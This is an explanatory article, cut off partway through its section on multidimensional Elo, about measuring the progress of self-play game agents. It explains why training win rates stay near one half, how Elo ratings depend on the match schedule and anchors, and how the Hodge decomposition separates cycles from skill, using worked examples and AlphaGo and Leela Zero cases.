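# Measuring the progress of self-play agents with Elo ratings, exploitability and Nash averaging

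## Self-play training and why its progress is hard to measure

Self-play trains a computer program to play a game by having it play against current or earlier versions of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to favor the actions that earned more. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned this way in the 1950s. Later programs that relied on self-play, wholly or in part, include TD-Gammon in backgammon, the AlphaGo series in Go, OpenAI Five in the team video game Dota 2 and AlphaStar in the strategy game StarCraft II.

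Self-play needs no strong opponent to start from, and it keeps the opposition at a suitable level. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), who trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, call this a natural curriculum in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. With a fixed opponent, an agent that becomes far stronger wins almost every game whatever it changes. The learning signal then nearly vanishes, as Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*.

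In self-play, an agent's opponent improves along with it, so the agent's win rate in training hardly changes and is a poor measure of progress. Researchers therefore use other measures. An Elo rating summarizes an agent's results against a pool of opponents as one number. Exploitability is the amount that an opponent designed specifically to beat the agent can win from it. Nash averaging scores each agent in a group against a particular weighted mixture of that group. These measures can give conflicting results for the same training run.

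### The self-play loop

Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, fit the many versions of self-play into a single loop:

1. Start with an agent, usually a neural network with random weights, and put a copy of it into a store of opponents.
2. Choose an opponent from the store. In the simplest version, naive self-play, this is always the latest copy.
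3. Play one or more games and record what the agent observed, what it did and who won.
4. Update the network with a reinforcement learning algorithm, which makes the actions that led to wins more likely.
5. Save a checkpoint (a frozen copy of the agent as it now stands), add it to the store, and perhaps throw out an old one.
6. Go back to step 2.

Versions of self-play training differ mainly in how they choose opponents and which checkpoints they keep. In *PyTAG* (2024), Balla, Long and colleagues trained agents on modern tabletop games for a million actions each, saving a checkpoint every 100,000 actions and keeping the last ten. They drew a new opponent every 20,000 steps, with a 50% chance of taking the newest. OpenAI Five played 80% of its games against its latest parameters and 20% against past ones, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The older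 opponents were meant to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets how to handle most opponents because a narrow set of tricks is enough to beat its immediate predecessor. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes a variant in which the network learns from games generated by a tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves.

### Why the training win rate stays near one half

In a game without draws, let p(v, w) be the probability that agent v beats agent w. One of them must win, so p(v, w) + p(w, v) = 1. When an agent plays itself, this becomes 2p(v, v) = 1, so p(v, v) is one half regardless of skill. A network with random weights wins half its games against itself, and so does a network that could beat every human. If one seat has an advantage, the result still holds on average, because the agent occupies both seats equally often.

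To account for draws, we score a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and call the average score over many games the payoff. One player's payoff is always the negative of the other's, which makes the game zero-sum, so an agent's payoff against itself is 0.

In practice the opponent often stays frozen for a while, and the learner pulls ahead. For one of the algorithms they compared, Hernandez and colleagues kept training until the agent won 72% of 50 games. But when a new copy of the learner replaces the opponent, the win rate drops back to one half, so the training curve does not show the learner's total improvement.

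As the argument predicts, Balla and colleagues found that the self-play win rate stayed close to 50% in most of their games. In tic-tac-toe it fell to near zero as the agents improved, because competent players draw. In Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, it fluctuated even while the same agent consistently beat the fixed programs used as outside opponents. A game's own score, where it has one, is a better measure of progress, and in the treasure-hunting game Diamant the agents' scores rose over training.

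Reward curves can also mislead in games with unequal roles. In the hide-and-seek experiments of Baker and colleagues, the hiders eventually learned to lock every loose box in place so that the seekers could not climb onto one, but the hiders' reward kept falling. Baker and colleagues suspect that teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) makes the general point that an agent's progress may not be visible in its scores, because its opponent also gets stronger. This point is now standard enough to appear in the manual for Unity's toolkit for training game agents, where the page *ELO Rating System* warns that cumulative reward depends entirely on the opponent's skill.

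### Log-odds and transitive games

The obvious remedy is to freeze some checkpoints and play them against each other. How to read the results depends on the structure of the game, and log-odds are a useful second scale for the results. If an agent wins with probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 0.5 gives log-odds of 0, 0.9 gives ln 9 (about 2.197), and 0.1 gives −2.197. Swapping the players flips the sign, as it does with payoffs.

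Log-odds are convenient because in some games they add. Suppose each agent v has a single number f(v), its strength, such that the log-odds of v beating w are always f(v) − f(w). Then the log-odds of the third checkpoint beating the first are the log-odds of the third beating the second plus those of the second beating the first. If each checkpoint has a 0.9 chance of beating the previous one, or odds of 9 to 1, the third has odds of 9 × 9 = 81 to 1 against the first, a probability of about 0.988. Such a function f is called a rating function, and Elo's formula assumes that one exists.

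A game is transitive if one ordering of strength determines who is favoured in every pairing. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the requirement that if A is favoured against B, and B against C, then A is favoured against C. Balduzzi and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which payoffs (or log-odds) are exact differences of ratings. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with probability 0.6, and A beats C with probability 0.9. These results fit the ordering A, B, C, so they are transitive in the looser sense, which is the one used from here on. They are not transitive in the stricter sense, because if log-odds were differences of ratings, the odds of 1.5 to 1 at each step would multiply to 2.25 to 1, and A would beat C with probability of about 0.69, not 0.9.

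### Cycles, mixed strategies and Nash equilibrium

Rock-paper-scissors doesn't meet even the looser condition, because paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors. A set of strategies in which each beats the next and the last beats the first is called a cycle, and it makes no sense to ask which strategy in it is strongest. According to Balduzzi and colleagues, cycles often arise when players move simultaneously or hide information from each other, as in poker or StarCraft. Most games mix cycles with ordinary differences in skill, and there are methods for separating the two.

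A rock-paper-scissors player does best to be unpredictable. A pure strategy always makes the same choice, while a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy, for instance one third each to rock, paper and scissors. Against that even mixture, each choice wins, loses and draws a third of the time, for an average payoff of 0. An opponent can exploit any other mixture. If a player chooses rock half the time and the others a quarter each, an opponent who always plays paper earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25 per game.

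When both players use the even mixture, they are in a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies, one per player and possibly mixed, where no player can gain by changing alone. In a symmetric zero-sum game, where both sides have the same options, an equilibrium strategy at least ties on average against every alternative. In a transitive game with a strongest agent, both players using that agent is an equilibrium.

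Self-play trains version t + 1 to beat version t, on the assumption that the new version will also beat all the older ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that naive self-play, which they call vanilla self-play, is effective in transitive games but can cycle in others. Hernandez and colleagues observed this cycling in a version of rock-paper-scissors with ten rounds per match, in which the agent remembers the last three. They saved 100 checkpoints from a run of naive self-play and played each against all the others. A checkpoint typically beat the one just before it and lost to the one just after, as it would under steady improvement, but against older checkpoints wins and losses alternated. Agents that trained against their entire history in the same game came much closer to steady improvement, with most checkpoints beating most of their predecessors, so the choice of opponents matters as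 well as the game. These results come from a single run per method, which the researchers describe as representative of many.

### Two invented runs

Two simplified training runs make the contrast exact.

In Run A, the game has three styles of play, rock, paper and scissors. Paper beats rock, scissors beats paper and rock beats scissors, each with probability 0.9. Two agents of the same style have an even chance. Self-play moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, so the fourth checkpoint plays exactly like the first and the cycle repeats.

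In Run B, each checkpoint is stronger than the one before it by the same log-odds, 2.197, and the log-odds between any two checkpoints are the sum of the steps between them. No agent in that game is stronger than the tenth checkpoint.

Both runs produce a training curve near one half, and in both runs every checkpoint beats its predecessor 90% of the time. Somebody who tested only neighbouring checkpoints could not tell the runs apart. The difference appears further back:

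| A checkpoint's opponent | Win probability, Run A | Win probability, Run B |
|---|---|---|
| An identical copy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The checkpoint one step earlier | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The checkpoint two steps earlier | 0.1 | 0.988 |
| The checkpoint three steps earlier | 0.5 | 0.9986 |

No rating function fits Run A, because paper would have to be rated 2.197 above rock, scissors 2.197 above paper and rock 2.197 above scissors, which would put rock 6.592 above itself. However long the run lasts, every checkpoint in Run A wins (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3, or exactly half, of its games against an even mixture of the three styles, which is the game's equilibrium. In Run B the equilibrium is the tenth checkpoint alone, and its odds of beating the first are 9^9 to 1, or about 387 million to 1.

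### Better against whom?

The agent in Run B improved against any opponent, so we can simply say that it got better. For Run A, we also have to say which opponents it got better against. The three measures use different opponents. Elo ratings use whichever opponents happen to be in the pool, exploitability uses the opponent that does best against the agent being evaluated, and Nash averaging uses the equilibrium mixture of a chosen population.

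Real runs tend to fall between the two. In *ShuttleArena*, Ding (2026) trained agents to play simulated badminton and tested checkpoints against 30 frozen opponents, with 200 rallies per pairing. Later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, but not in a clean order. Ding argues that no single number can fully evaluate such agents, since an agent may improve against the current pool while getting worse against an older style. Some of the irregularity must be noise, because near an even score, 200 rallies leave an uncertainty of about 7 percentage points either way.

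Progress in self-play is hard to measure even against fixed opponents. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) tracks the newest network's win rate against a pool of its predecessors, which takes less computation than Elo ratings but covers only opponents from the same training run. A high win rate against outside opponents may not reflect general skill either. In earlier work by Balla and colleagues, tic-tac-toe agents trained against a random player or a program that looks one move ahead beat those opponents in 96% and 100% of games, respectively, but the skill did not carry over to an opponent that searches further ahead.

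Testing against a shared reference opponent can also fail to show which of two agents is better. *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (2026) compares two training methods for a Chinese card game over ten matched pairs of runs. Both methods improved against a frozen parent agent, but their results against each other stayed close to zero. Progress against the parent therefore didn't show which method was better, or whether either was. These results aren't evidence of a cycle, because two methods that improve equally in a transitive game would produce the same pattern.

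"Progress" is ambiguous in another way besides the choice of opponent. It can mean that a number is rising or that training is producing agents that play better against the opponents one cares about, and the first may not reflect the second. A separate question is whether the agent has something like a goal of winning, and whether that goal stays the same from one checkpoint to the next. Whether the training process has a fixed objective is different again, since a process can climb towards something that no agent within it represents. Balduzzi and colleagues set inner aims aside from the start. They adopt what they call a strict form of behaviourism, in which an agent is "all that it can do", and characterise it by its interactions with all other agents. On this view, two networks with the same results against every opponent are interchangeable, even if one plans to win and the other has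 only picked up good habits.

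## How Elo ratings are computed and what they depend on

Arpad Elo designed his rating system for chess players, and AI researchers use it almost unchanged to rate checkpoints. Each agent has a single rating, and the difference between two agents' ratings gives a predicted win probability. As agents play, their ratings move towards values that predict the results better. The final ratings can depend on which agents played each other and how often.

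### The model and the update rule

Write r(v) for the rating of agent v, and q(v, w) for the predicted probability that v beats w, to keep it apart from the true probability p(v, w). In the form that Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) give in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, the model is

q(v, w) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r(w) − r(v))/400)).

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 as v's lead in rating grows. A lead of 100 points predicts a 64% chance of winning, 200 points 76%, 400 points 91% and 800 points 99%. Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so a rating difference is the log-odds of winning in another unit, with one unit of natural log-odds equal to 400/ln 10, or about 173.7 points. The numbers 10 and 400 are conventions.

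After each game, the system compares the result with the prediction and shifts both ratings:

new r(v) = r(v) + K × (S − q(v, w))
new r(w) = r(w) − K × (S − q(v, w))

Here S is 1 if v won, 0 if it lost and one half for a draw, which is the payoff rescaled from [−1, +1] to [0, 1]. K sets the step size, and Elo's own updates used 16 or 32. One agent gains what the other loses, so the total number of points never changes.

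The manual for Unity's toolkit gives an example with K = 16. Two new agents both start at 1200, so each is predicted to win half the time. The winner gains 16 × (1 − 0.5) = 8 points and rises to 1208, while the loser drops to 1192. When the ratings are 2100 and 1800, the higher-rated agent has a predicted 85% chance of winning. It gains only 2.4 points if it wins and loses 13.6 if it loses. If the prediction is right, its average change is zero, because the expected gain (0.849 × 2.4) and the expected loss (0.151 × 13.6) are both about 2.05 points. If it wins more than 85% of the time, its lead tends to grow.

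### The update as gradient descent

The update rule looks like a piece of bookkeeping, but it is also a standard learning algorithm. Log loss is a penalty for probability forecasts, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. For a single game it is

L = −S ln q − (1 − S) ln(1 − q).

In the example above, the loss is −ln 0.849, about 0.16, if the 2100-rated agent wins, and −ln 0.151, about 1.89, if it loses. Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving each rating a small step against the loss's slope. If we measure ratings in log-odds, q changes at the rate q(1 − q) as r(v) increases, so the slope of L is −S(1 − q) + (1 − S)q = q − S. Each step therefore adds a multiple of S − q to r(v), which is Elo's update. Balduzzi and colleagues call the procedure online gradient descent, where "online" means that the ratings change after each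 game.

A rating updated this way never fully settles, because every new result changes it. A larger K makes the rating follow an improving agent more quickly but also makes it noisier. With frozen checkpoints, an evaluator can avoid this trade-off by collecting all the games first and finding the ratings that minimize the total log loss. This is logistic regression, and the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero curves discussed below come from a Bayesian version of it.

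### Where the ratings settle

Suppose every agent in a pool plays every other equally often (a full round robin). The slope of the total loss with respect to r(v) is then the sum of q(v, w) − p(v, w) over all opponents w. The ratings stop moving when this sum is zero for every agent, which means that each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Balduzzi and colleagues put the win probabilities in a table with one row per agent, and state that Elo ratings are stationary exactly when the observed and predicted tables have the same row sums.

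Elo ratings therefore depend only on the row totals, so very different tables can lead to the same ratings. Pure rock, paper and scissors each win one game and lose one, so all three receive the same rating. Elo then predicts an even chance in every pairing, although every outcome is certain. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that Elo has no predictive power in such a game, and they propose a version that represents cycles by giving each agent several numbers.

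Most evaluations don't use a full round robin. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, let the match schedule vary. They write it as a matrix that gives the probability that each pair meets. If m(v, w) is that probability, the ratings are stable when, for every agent v,

the sum over w of m(v, w) × p(v, w) = the sum over w of m(v, w) × q(v, w).

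Actual and predicted wins must still agree, but each opponent now counts in proportion to how often it appears. Hamilton and colleagues call a set of ratings that meets this condition a final Elo score. They define it only as a point where the expected rating change is zero, because they could not prove that the fluctuating ratings have a long-run distribution.

They then prove that a final score exists and is unique if the schedule is connected, meaning that a chain of games links any two agents. To prove existence, they show that the average update moves ratings back inwards when they are very far from the centre. The update therefore maps a large enough ball of possible ratings into itself, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the ball contains a set of ratings that the average update leaves unchanged. The argument uses the log-odds of each pairing, so it needs win probabilities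 strictly between 0 and 1. If an agent always beats an opponent, its best-fitting lead over that opponent is infinite.

The solution is also unique, except that adding the same constant to every rating changes no prediction. Suppose two solutions differed by more than a constant, and take the agents whose ratings rise the most from the first to the second. Their predicted chances against each other are the same in both solutions, and their chances against everyone else are higher in the second. Since the schedule is connected, at least one of them plays someone outside the group, so its predicted wins are higher in the second solution. But its actual wins are the same, so the two solutions can't both be stable. Hamilton and colleagues fix the constant by making the ratings sum to zero.

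### Different schedules give different ratings

For any one schedule, Elo gives a single set of ratings. Hamilton and colleagues' main theorem is that if the log-odds are not exact differences of a rating function, at least two schedules give different ratings. The proof uses the simplest connected schedules, called spanning trees, which link all the agents without a loop. For four agents, a spanning tree has three pairings.

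1. Let only the pairs in the tree play. An agent at the tip of a branch has a single opponent, so its predicted wins match its actual wins only if the rating difference equals the log-odds of that one pairing.
2. Remove that agent and repeat the argument on the smaller tree. Every linked pair ends up with exactly the right rating difference.
3. There is only one path between any two agents in a tree. The difference between their ratings is the sum of the log-odds along that path.
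4. If the log-odds are not differences of a rating function, there are two agents joined by two possible paths whose sums disagree.
5. Build one spanning tree around the first path and another around the second. The two schedules give those two agents different rating differences, which proves the theorem.

In Run A, each style beats the one it counters with probability 0.9, which corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log10(9), or about 382 points. If the only matches are rock against paper and paper against scissors, scissors finishes 763 points above rock. If the only matches are rock against paper and rock against scissors, scissors finishes 382 points below rock. In both cases, the ratings exactly fit the win probabilities in the matches played.

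This can happen without cycles. In the earlier example, agent A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.6, and A beats C with probability 0.9. A's rating is about 141 points (2 × 70.4) above C's if computed from their matches against B, but 382 points above if computed from their matches against each other.

How much the schedule matters depends on how far the log-odds are from additive. Hamilton and colleagues also study players who choose only between rock and scissors, with a coin toss to settle draws. If three players choose rock 75%, 50% and 25% of the time, each beats the next 62.5% of the time and the first beats the last 75% of the time. Adding the two neighbouring gaps puts the first player 177 Elo points above the last, while their direct win rate implies 191, a difference too small for most evaluations to detect.

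Schedules can also change without anyone deciding to change them. In a mailing-list thread, *CGOS source on github* (2021), a Go programmer who signs as Rémi discusses a drift in the ratings on a server where Go programs play each other. He suggests that the ratings may have drifted because an older generation of programs left the server. Those programs beat the weak program GNU Go easily and lost easily to the newer neural networks. When they were present, the networks' ratings rose higher than when the networks' ratings depended on games played directly against GNU Go. He presents this as a hypothesis to check against the data, but it is what we would expect from the theorem.

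Many matchmaking systems pair agents with similar ratings, so the schedule changes as the ratings do. Hamilton and colleagues assume a fixed schedule in their theorem, and they connect the ratings' dependence on the schedule to an earlier finding that ratings may not converge when pairings are adaptive.

### Elo ratings for Run A and Run B

In both invented runs, each checkpoint beats its predecessor 90% of the time. If each checkpoint plays only its predecessor, the matchups form a spanning tree and each step adds 400 × log10(0.9/0.1) = 381.7 points, so the fourth checkpoint is rated 1,145 points above the first. That gap is correct in Run B. In Run A, the first and fourth checkpoints play identically, yet Elo predicts that the fourth wins about 729 games for every one it loses. A tenth checkpoint in Run A, also playing rock, would be rated 3,435 points above the first.

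Now let all four checkpoints of Run A play a full round robin. They play rock, paper, scissors and rock, and their expected wins over three games are:

- Checkpoint 1 (rock): 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.5
- Checkpoint 2 (paper): 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.9
- Checkpoint 3 (scissors): 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.1
- Checkpoint 4 (rock): 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.5

Ratings of 0, +72, −72 and 0 reproduce these totals. A lead of 72 points predicts a win probability of 0.602, and a lead of 144 predicts 0.696. Checkpoint 2 therefore has 0.602 + 0.602 + 0.696 = 1.90 predicted wins, checkpoint 3 has 0.398 + 0.398 + 0.304 = 1.10, and the two rocks have 0.5 + 0.398 + 0.602 = 1.50 each. The first and last checkpoints now have the same rating, as they should. The individual predictions are still poor. For example, the ratings imply a 70% chance that paper beats scissors, but the real chance is 10%. Paper has the highest rating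 only because the pool contains two copies of rock.

A full round robin among hundreds of checkpoints takes a lot of games, so it is useful to know how much a few extra games help. Suppose the fourth checkpoint also plays the first, as often as each neighbouring pair plays. The rating gap between neighbours then shrinks to 77 points. For every two games the fourth checkpoint plays, one against the third and one against the first, it wins 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 on average. The ratings predict the same total, 0.609 + 0.791 = 1.4. But if the fourth and first play only a tenth as often as neighbours do, the gap between neighbours is still 302 points.

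| Match schedule | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, each against its predecessor only | 0 | 382 | 763 | 1,145 |
| Run A, as above, plus a few games of 4 against 1 (a tenth as many) | 0 | 302 | 604 | 906 |
| Run A, as above, with as many games of 4 against 1 | 0 | 77 | 154 | 231 |
| Run A, full round robin | 0 | 72 | −72 | 0 |
| Run A, each against checkpoint 1 only | 0 | 382 | −382 | 0 |
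| Run B, any connected schedule | 0 | 382 | 763 | 1,145 |

According to Unity's manual, the Elo value "should steadily increase" if training works correctly. But a steady increase doesn't prove that training is working, because a cycle also produces one when the games are mostly between neighbours, as in Run A. An easy check is to recompute the ratings from a different selection of games. In Run B, this changes the ratings only by sampling noise.

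### Transitive games that Elo misranks

Elo can rank agents in the wrong order even when the game is transitive and the ratings come from a full round robin. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) gives an example with three players. Player 1 beats both of the others with probability γ, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability δ. Both probabilities are above 0.5, so the correct order is 1, 2, 3. But when γ is close to 0.5 and δ is close to 1, player 2 receives a higher Elo rating than player 1.

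The row sums explain why. Player 1 expects 2γ wins against its two opponents, and player 2 expects (1 − γ) + δ. In a full round robin, a higher total always means a higher rating, so Elo puts player 2 first whenever δ is greater than 3γ − 1. Take γ = 0.55 and δ = 0.95:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Total wins | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0 |
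| Player 2 | 0.45 | – | 0.95 | 1.40 | +77 |
| Player 3 | 0.45 | 0.05 | – | 0.50 | −155 |

These ratings predict that player 2 beats player 1 in 61% of their games, but it wins 45%. If players 1 and 3 did not play each other, player 1 would be rated 35 points above player 2, which is the correct order.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the rating is for. Bertrand and colleagues want it to predict who wins a given match, and by that standard Elo is wrong here. But player 2 wins more games in total against this pool, so someone who expects to meet opponents in these proportions might reasonably prefer player 2. In self-play, a new checkpoint can likewise lose narrowly to its predecessor and still receive a higher rating if it has become much better at beating weak early checkpoints.

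### How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero computed their curves

The best-known Elo curves in self-play come from DeepMind's Go programs. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, starting from random play. Every 1,000 training steps, the system saved a checkpoint, which played 400 games against the best network so far. If the checkpoint won more than 55% of them, it replaced that network and generated the next self-play games.

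The 55% threshold for promoting a checkpoint was meant "to avoid selecting on noise alone". Over 400 games between equally strong players, the measured win rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so a checkpoint that is no better than its opponent would pass about one time in fifty. A true win rate of 55% is worth about 35 Elo points. A rating curve built by adding up the results of successful promotion matches would overstate progress somewhat, even in a transitive game, because a checkpoint that got lucky is more likely to pass. For the published curves, the team used the BayesElo program to compute ratings from evaluation games between players from different training iterations. They also included games against outside programs, whose ratings they fixed at previously published values.

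Such outside players are called anchors. The team's final comparison was a tournament between several versions of AlphaGo at five seconds per move. They anchored AlphaGo Fan and the older programs Crazy Stone, Pachi and GnuGo to previous ratings. They also included the results of AlphaGo's matches against the human professionals Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because without them AlphaGo's ratings would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185, AlphaGo Master 4,858, AlphaGo Lee 3,739 and AlphaGo Fan 3,144.

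Zero's 327-point lead over Master predicts that it wins 87% of their games. It won 89 of 100 in a separate match at two hours per player, close to the prediction. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* also reports that learning went smoothly, without the oscillations and forgetting described in earlier work. A smooth curve from games between nearby iterations would be weak evidence for that, as Run A shows. Zero's 100–0 win against AlphaGo Lee after three days of training is much better evidence of improvement, though it comes from a single opponent.

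AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess and shogi, dropped the promotion step. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that was updated continually, with the latest version always generating the games. The Elo curve for each game was computed from a tournament, at one second per move, between iterations of the network and one baseline program: Stockfish in chess, Elmo in shogi and AlphaGo Lee in Go. The baseline's rating came from published values, so the height of the whole curve depended on games against a single outside player.

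Frequent draws compress the Elo scale in top-level chess. AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. Counting draws as half a win, it scored 64%, which corresponds to an advantage of only 100 Elo points. In Go, AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero in 60 of 100 games and lost the other 40, which corresponds to an advantage of 70 points. The same Elo gap can therefore correspond to very different records of wins, draws and losses in different games.

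The formula printed in both papers can mislead anyone trying to reproduce the numbers. It uses the exponential function with a constant of 1/400, which would give a player with a 200-point lead a 62% chance of winning. The AlphaGo Zero paper states elsewhere that a 200-point lead corresponds to a 75% chance, which fits the usual formula with powers of ten.

### Inflation and anchors

Volunteers working on Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, later met a problem called "self-play bias". In the forum thread *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, one poster illustrates it with round numbers. Suppose version 144 is rated 11,300 and an outside program called Elf beats it 85% of the time, which puts Elf at 11,600. After a few more versions, each of which beat the previous one about 55% of the time, Leela Zero is rated 11,530. Elf should now win about 60% of its games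 against Leela Zero, but it wins 80%. Leela Zero has gained 230 points on its own scale but only about 60 against Elf.

It isn't clear from the poster's example why the gains shrink. The cause could be a partial cycle, lucky promotions, or log-odds that don't add up in a game that is otherwise transitive. In another thread, *LZ's progression*, a poster describes a full cycle. Version A might beat version B because B misreads ladders (a common capturing sequence in Go), B might beat C because C is bad at capturing races, and C might beat A because C has the best overall judgement of positions. If each beat the next more than 55% of the time and training promoted them in the right order, the rating would keep rising while the program cycled through the same strengths and weaknesses. He suggested testing candidates against several earlier versions instead of only the last one.

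Later projects have become more careful. The public training site of KataGo, another open-source Go program, has based its ratings on more than a million games played specifically for rating. According to the site, the ratings may still be "mildly inflated due to only playing other KataGo nets". KataGo's developer explains in the thread *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* that the site chooses its strongest network by subtracting two standard deviations of uncertainty from each rating and taking the highest result. This guards against picking a network that was lucky in a few games, but it can't correct for opponents that all come from the same training run.

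Only differences between ratings affect predictions, so the absolute numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of zero. AlphaGo Zero's 5,185 and Leela Zero's 11,300 come from different pools with different starting points, so they don't show that Leela Zero was stronger. Comparing the two programs would require games between them or against shared opponents, and with shared opponents the result could depend on which ones were used.

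An Elo rating can depend heavily on the choice of reference players. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimated an AlphaZero agent's rating on the scale of a website that ranks human professionals, and got 3,813, 3,419 and 3,174 using different reference players. The highest and lowest estimates are 639 points apart, which corresponds to odds of about 40 to 1. One difficulty is that the agent was 1,868 points stronger than Pachi, one of the programs linking it to the human scale. At that distance, Pachi should win about one game in 47,000, so direct games would reveal almost nothing about the exact gap. The paper cautions that the exact rating is unreliable.

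Perfect play is a better anchor in games where a program can achieve it. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on the board game Hex, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He took 2,800 snapshots during training and played them against each other for 1,024 games per pair, half with each colour, or about 700 million games in all. The program MoHex can play perfectly on boards of these sizes, so Jones fixed its rating at zero and linked his agents to it by playing the best of them against MoHex. An agent rated −50 is therefore almost perfect, and no agent's true rating can be above zero.

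Anchoring the ratings to a perfect player gives the scale a ceiling, so the curves show both how much an agent has improved and how much it could still improve. Ratings below the ceiling still depend on Elo's assumption that strength can be measured on a single scale, which Jones calls the system's central limitation. The method also requires a perfect player, which rules out full-size Go, chess and most of the other games self-play is famous for.

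## Cycles among strategies: separating them from skill and how common they are

One rating per agent can reproduce a table of results only if, for any agents A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating C equal the log-odds of A beating B plus the log-odds of B beating C. An evaluator with the full table can test this and measure how much of the table the ratings leave unexplained. How much the unexplained part matters for self-play depends on how common cycles are in real games and whether they occur among strong players or mostly among weak ones.

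### Splitting a table of results into two parts

Write A(v, w) for the log-odds of agent v beating agent w, so that A(w, v) = −A(v, w). Balduzzi and colleagues split the table using the Hodge decomposition, a theorem about flows on networks. For a pool of n agents, the steps are:

1. Average each agent's row of log-odds, counting 0 for the agent against itself. Call the average r(v).
2. For each pair, take the difference r(v) − r(w). This is the transitive part of the table.
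3. Subtract that difference from A(v, w). The remainder is the cyclic part.

The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squared entries add up to the original table's sum. The cyclic part's share of that total therefore measures how much the row averages leave out.

The cyclic part for agents v and w is the average, over every agent u in the pool, of the log-odds summed round the loop, A(v, w) + A(w, u) + A(u, v). If a rating function f fits the results exactly, then A(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) for every pair, so the terms cancel and every loop sum is 0. Conversely, if every loop sum is 0, then A(v, w) = A(v, u) − A(w, u) for every pair and any fixed agent u, so giving each agent v the rating A(v, u) reproduces the whole table. A rating function that fits the results exactly therefore exists if and only if every loop sum is 0.

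Rock, paper and scissors fail this test by a wide margin when each wins its good matchup with probability 0.9:

| Log-odds of row beating column | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −2.197 | +2.197 | 0 |
| Paper | +2.197 | 0 | −2.197 | 0 |
| Scissors | −2.197 | +2.197 | 0 | 0 |

Every row averages 0, so the transitive part is 0 everywhere and the whole table is cyclic. The sum around the loop from paper to rock to scissors and back to paper is 6.592, the same excess that ruled out a rating function for Run A.

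A table can have a cyclic part without containing a cycle, because "cyclic" here means only "not additive". In the earlier example, agent A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.6, and A beats C with probability 0.9. The log-odds are 0.405, 0.405 and 2.197, so the loop sum is 0.405 + 0.405 − 2.197 = −1.386, and no set of ratings can reproduce all three exactly. The row averages of 0.868, 0 and −0.868 still rank the agents correctly, and the cyclic part makes up about 12% of the sum of squared log-odds. To find an actual cycle, the evaluator has to check which agent is favoured in each pairing.

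The decomposition also depends on the pool. With the four checkpoints of Run A, the second copy of rock raises the row average for paper to 0.549, or 95 Elo points, compared with an Elo rating of 72. The two methods are sure to agree only when the log-odds are additive. The loop sum for a given triple doesn't depend on the pool, because it involves only those three agents.

With a finite number of games, a loop sum is rarely exactly zero. For three nearly even pairings with 200 games each, its standard error is about 0.24, so a value of 0.4 could easily be due to chance. Pairings that one side always wins cause a separate problem, because their log-odds are infinite.

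### Multidimensional Elo

If one number per agent is too few, the natural remedy is to use more. Balduzzi and colleagues propose multidimensional Elo, or mElo, which keeps the ordinary rating r(v) and adds a short vector. In the simplest version the vector has two entries, x(v) and y(v), and the predicted probability that v beats w is

q(v, w) = σ(r(v) − r(w) + x(v) × y(w) − y(v) × x(w)).

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds into a probability, so the ratings are in log-odds rather than Elo points. Swapping v and w flips the sign of everything inside the brackets, so the two win probabilities sum to 1. Each extra pair of entries in the vectors adds another term of the same form, and plain Elo uses no vectors.

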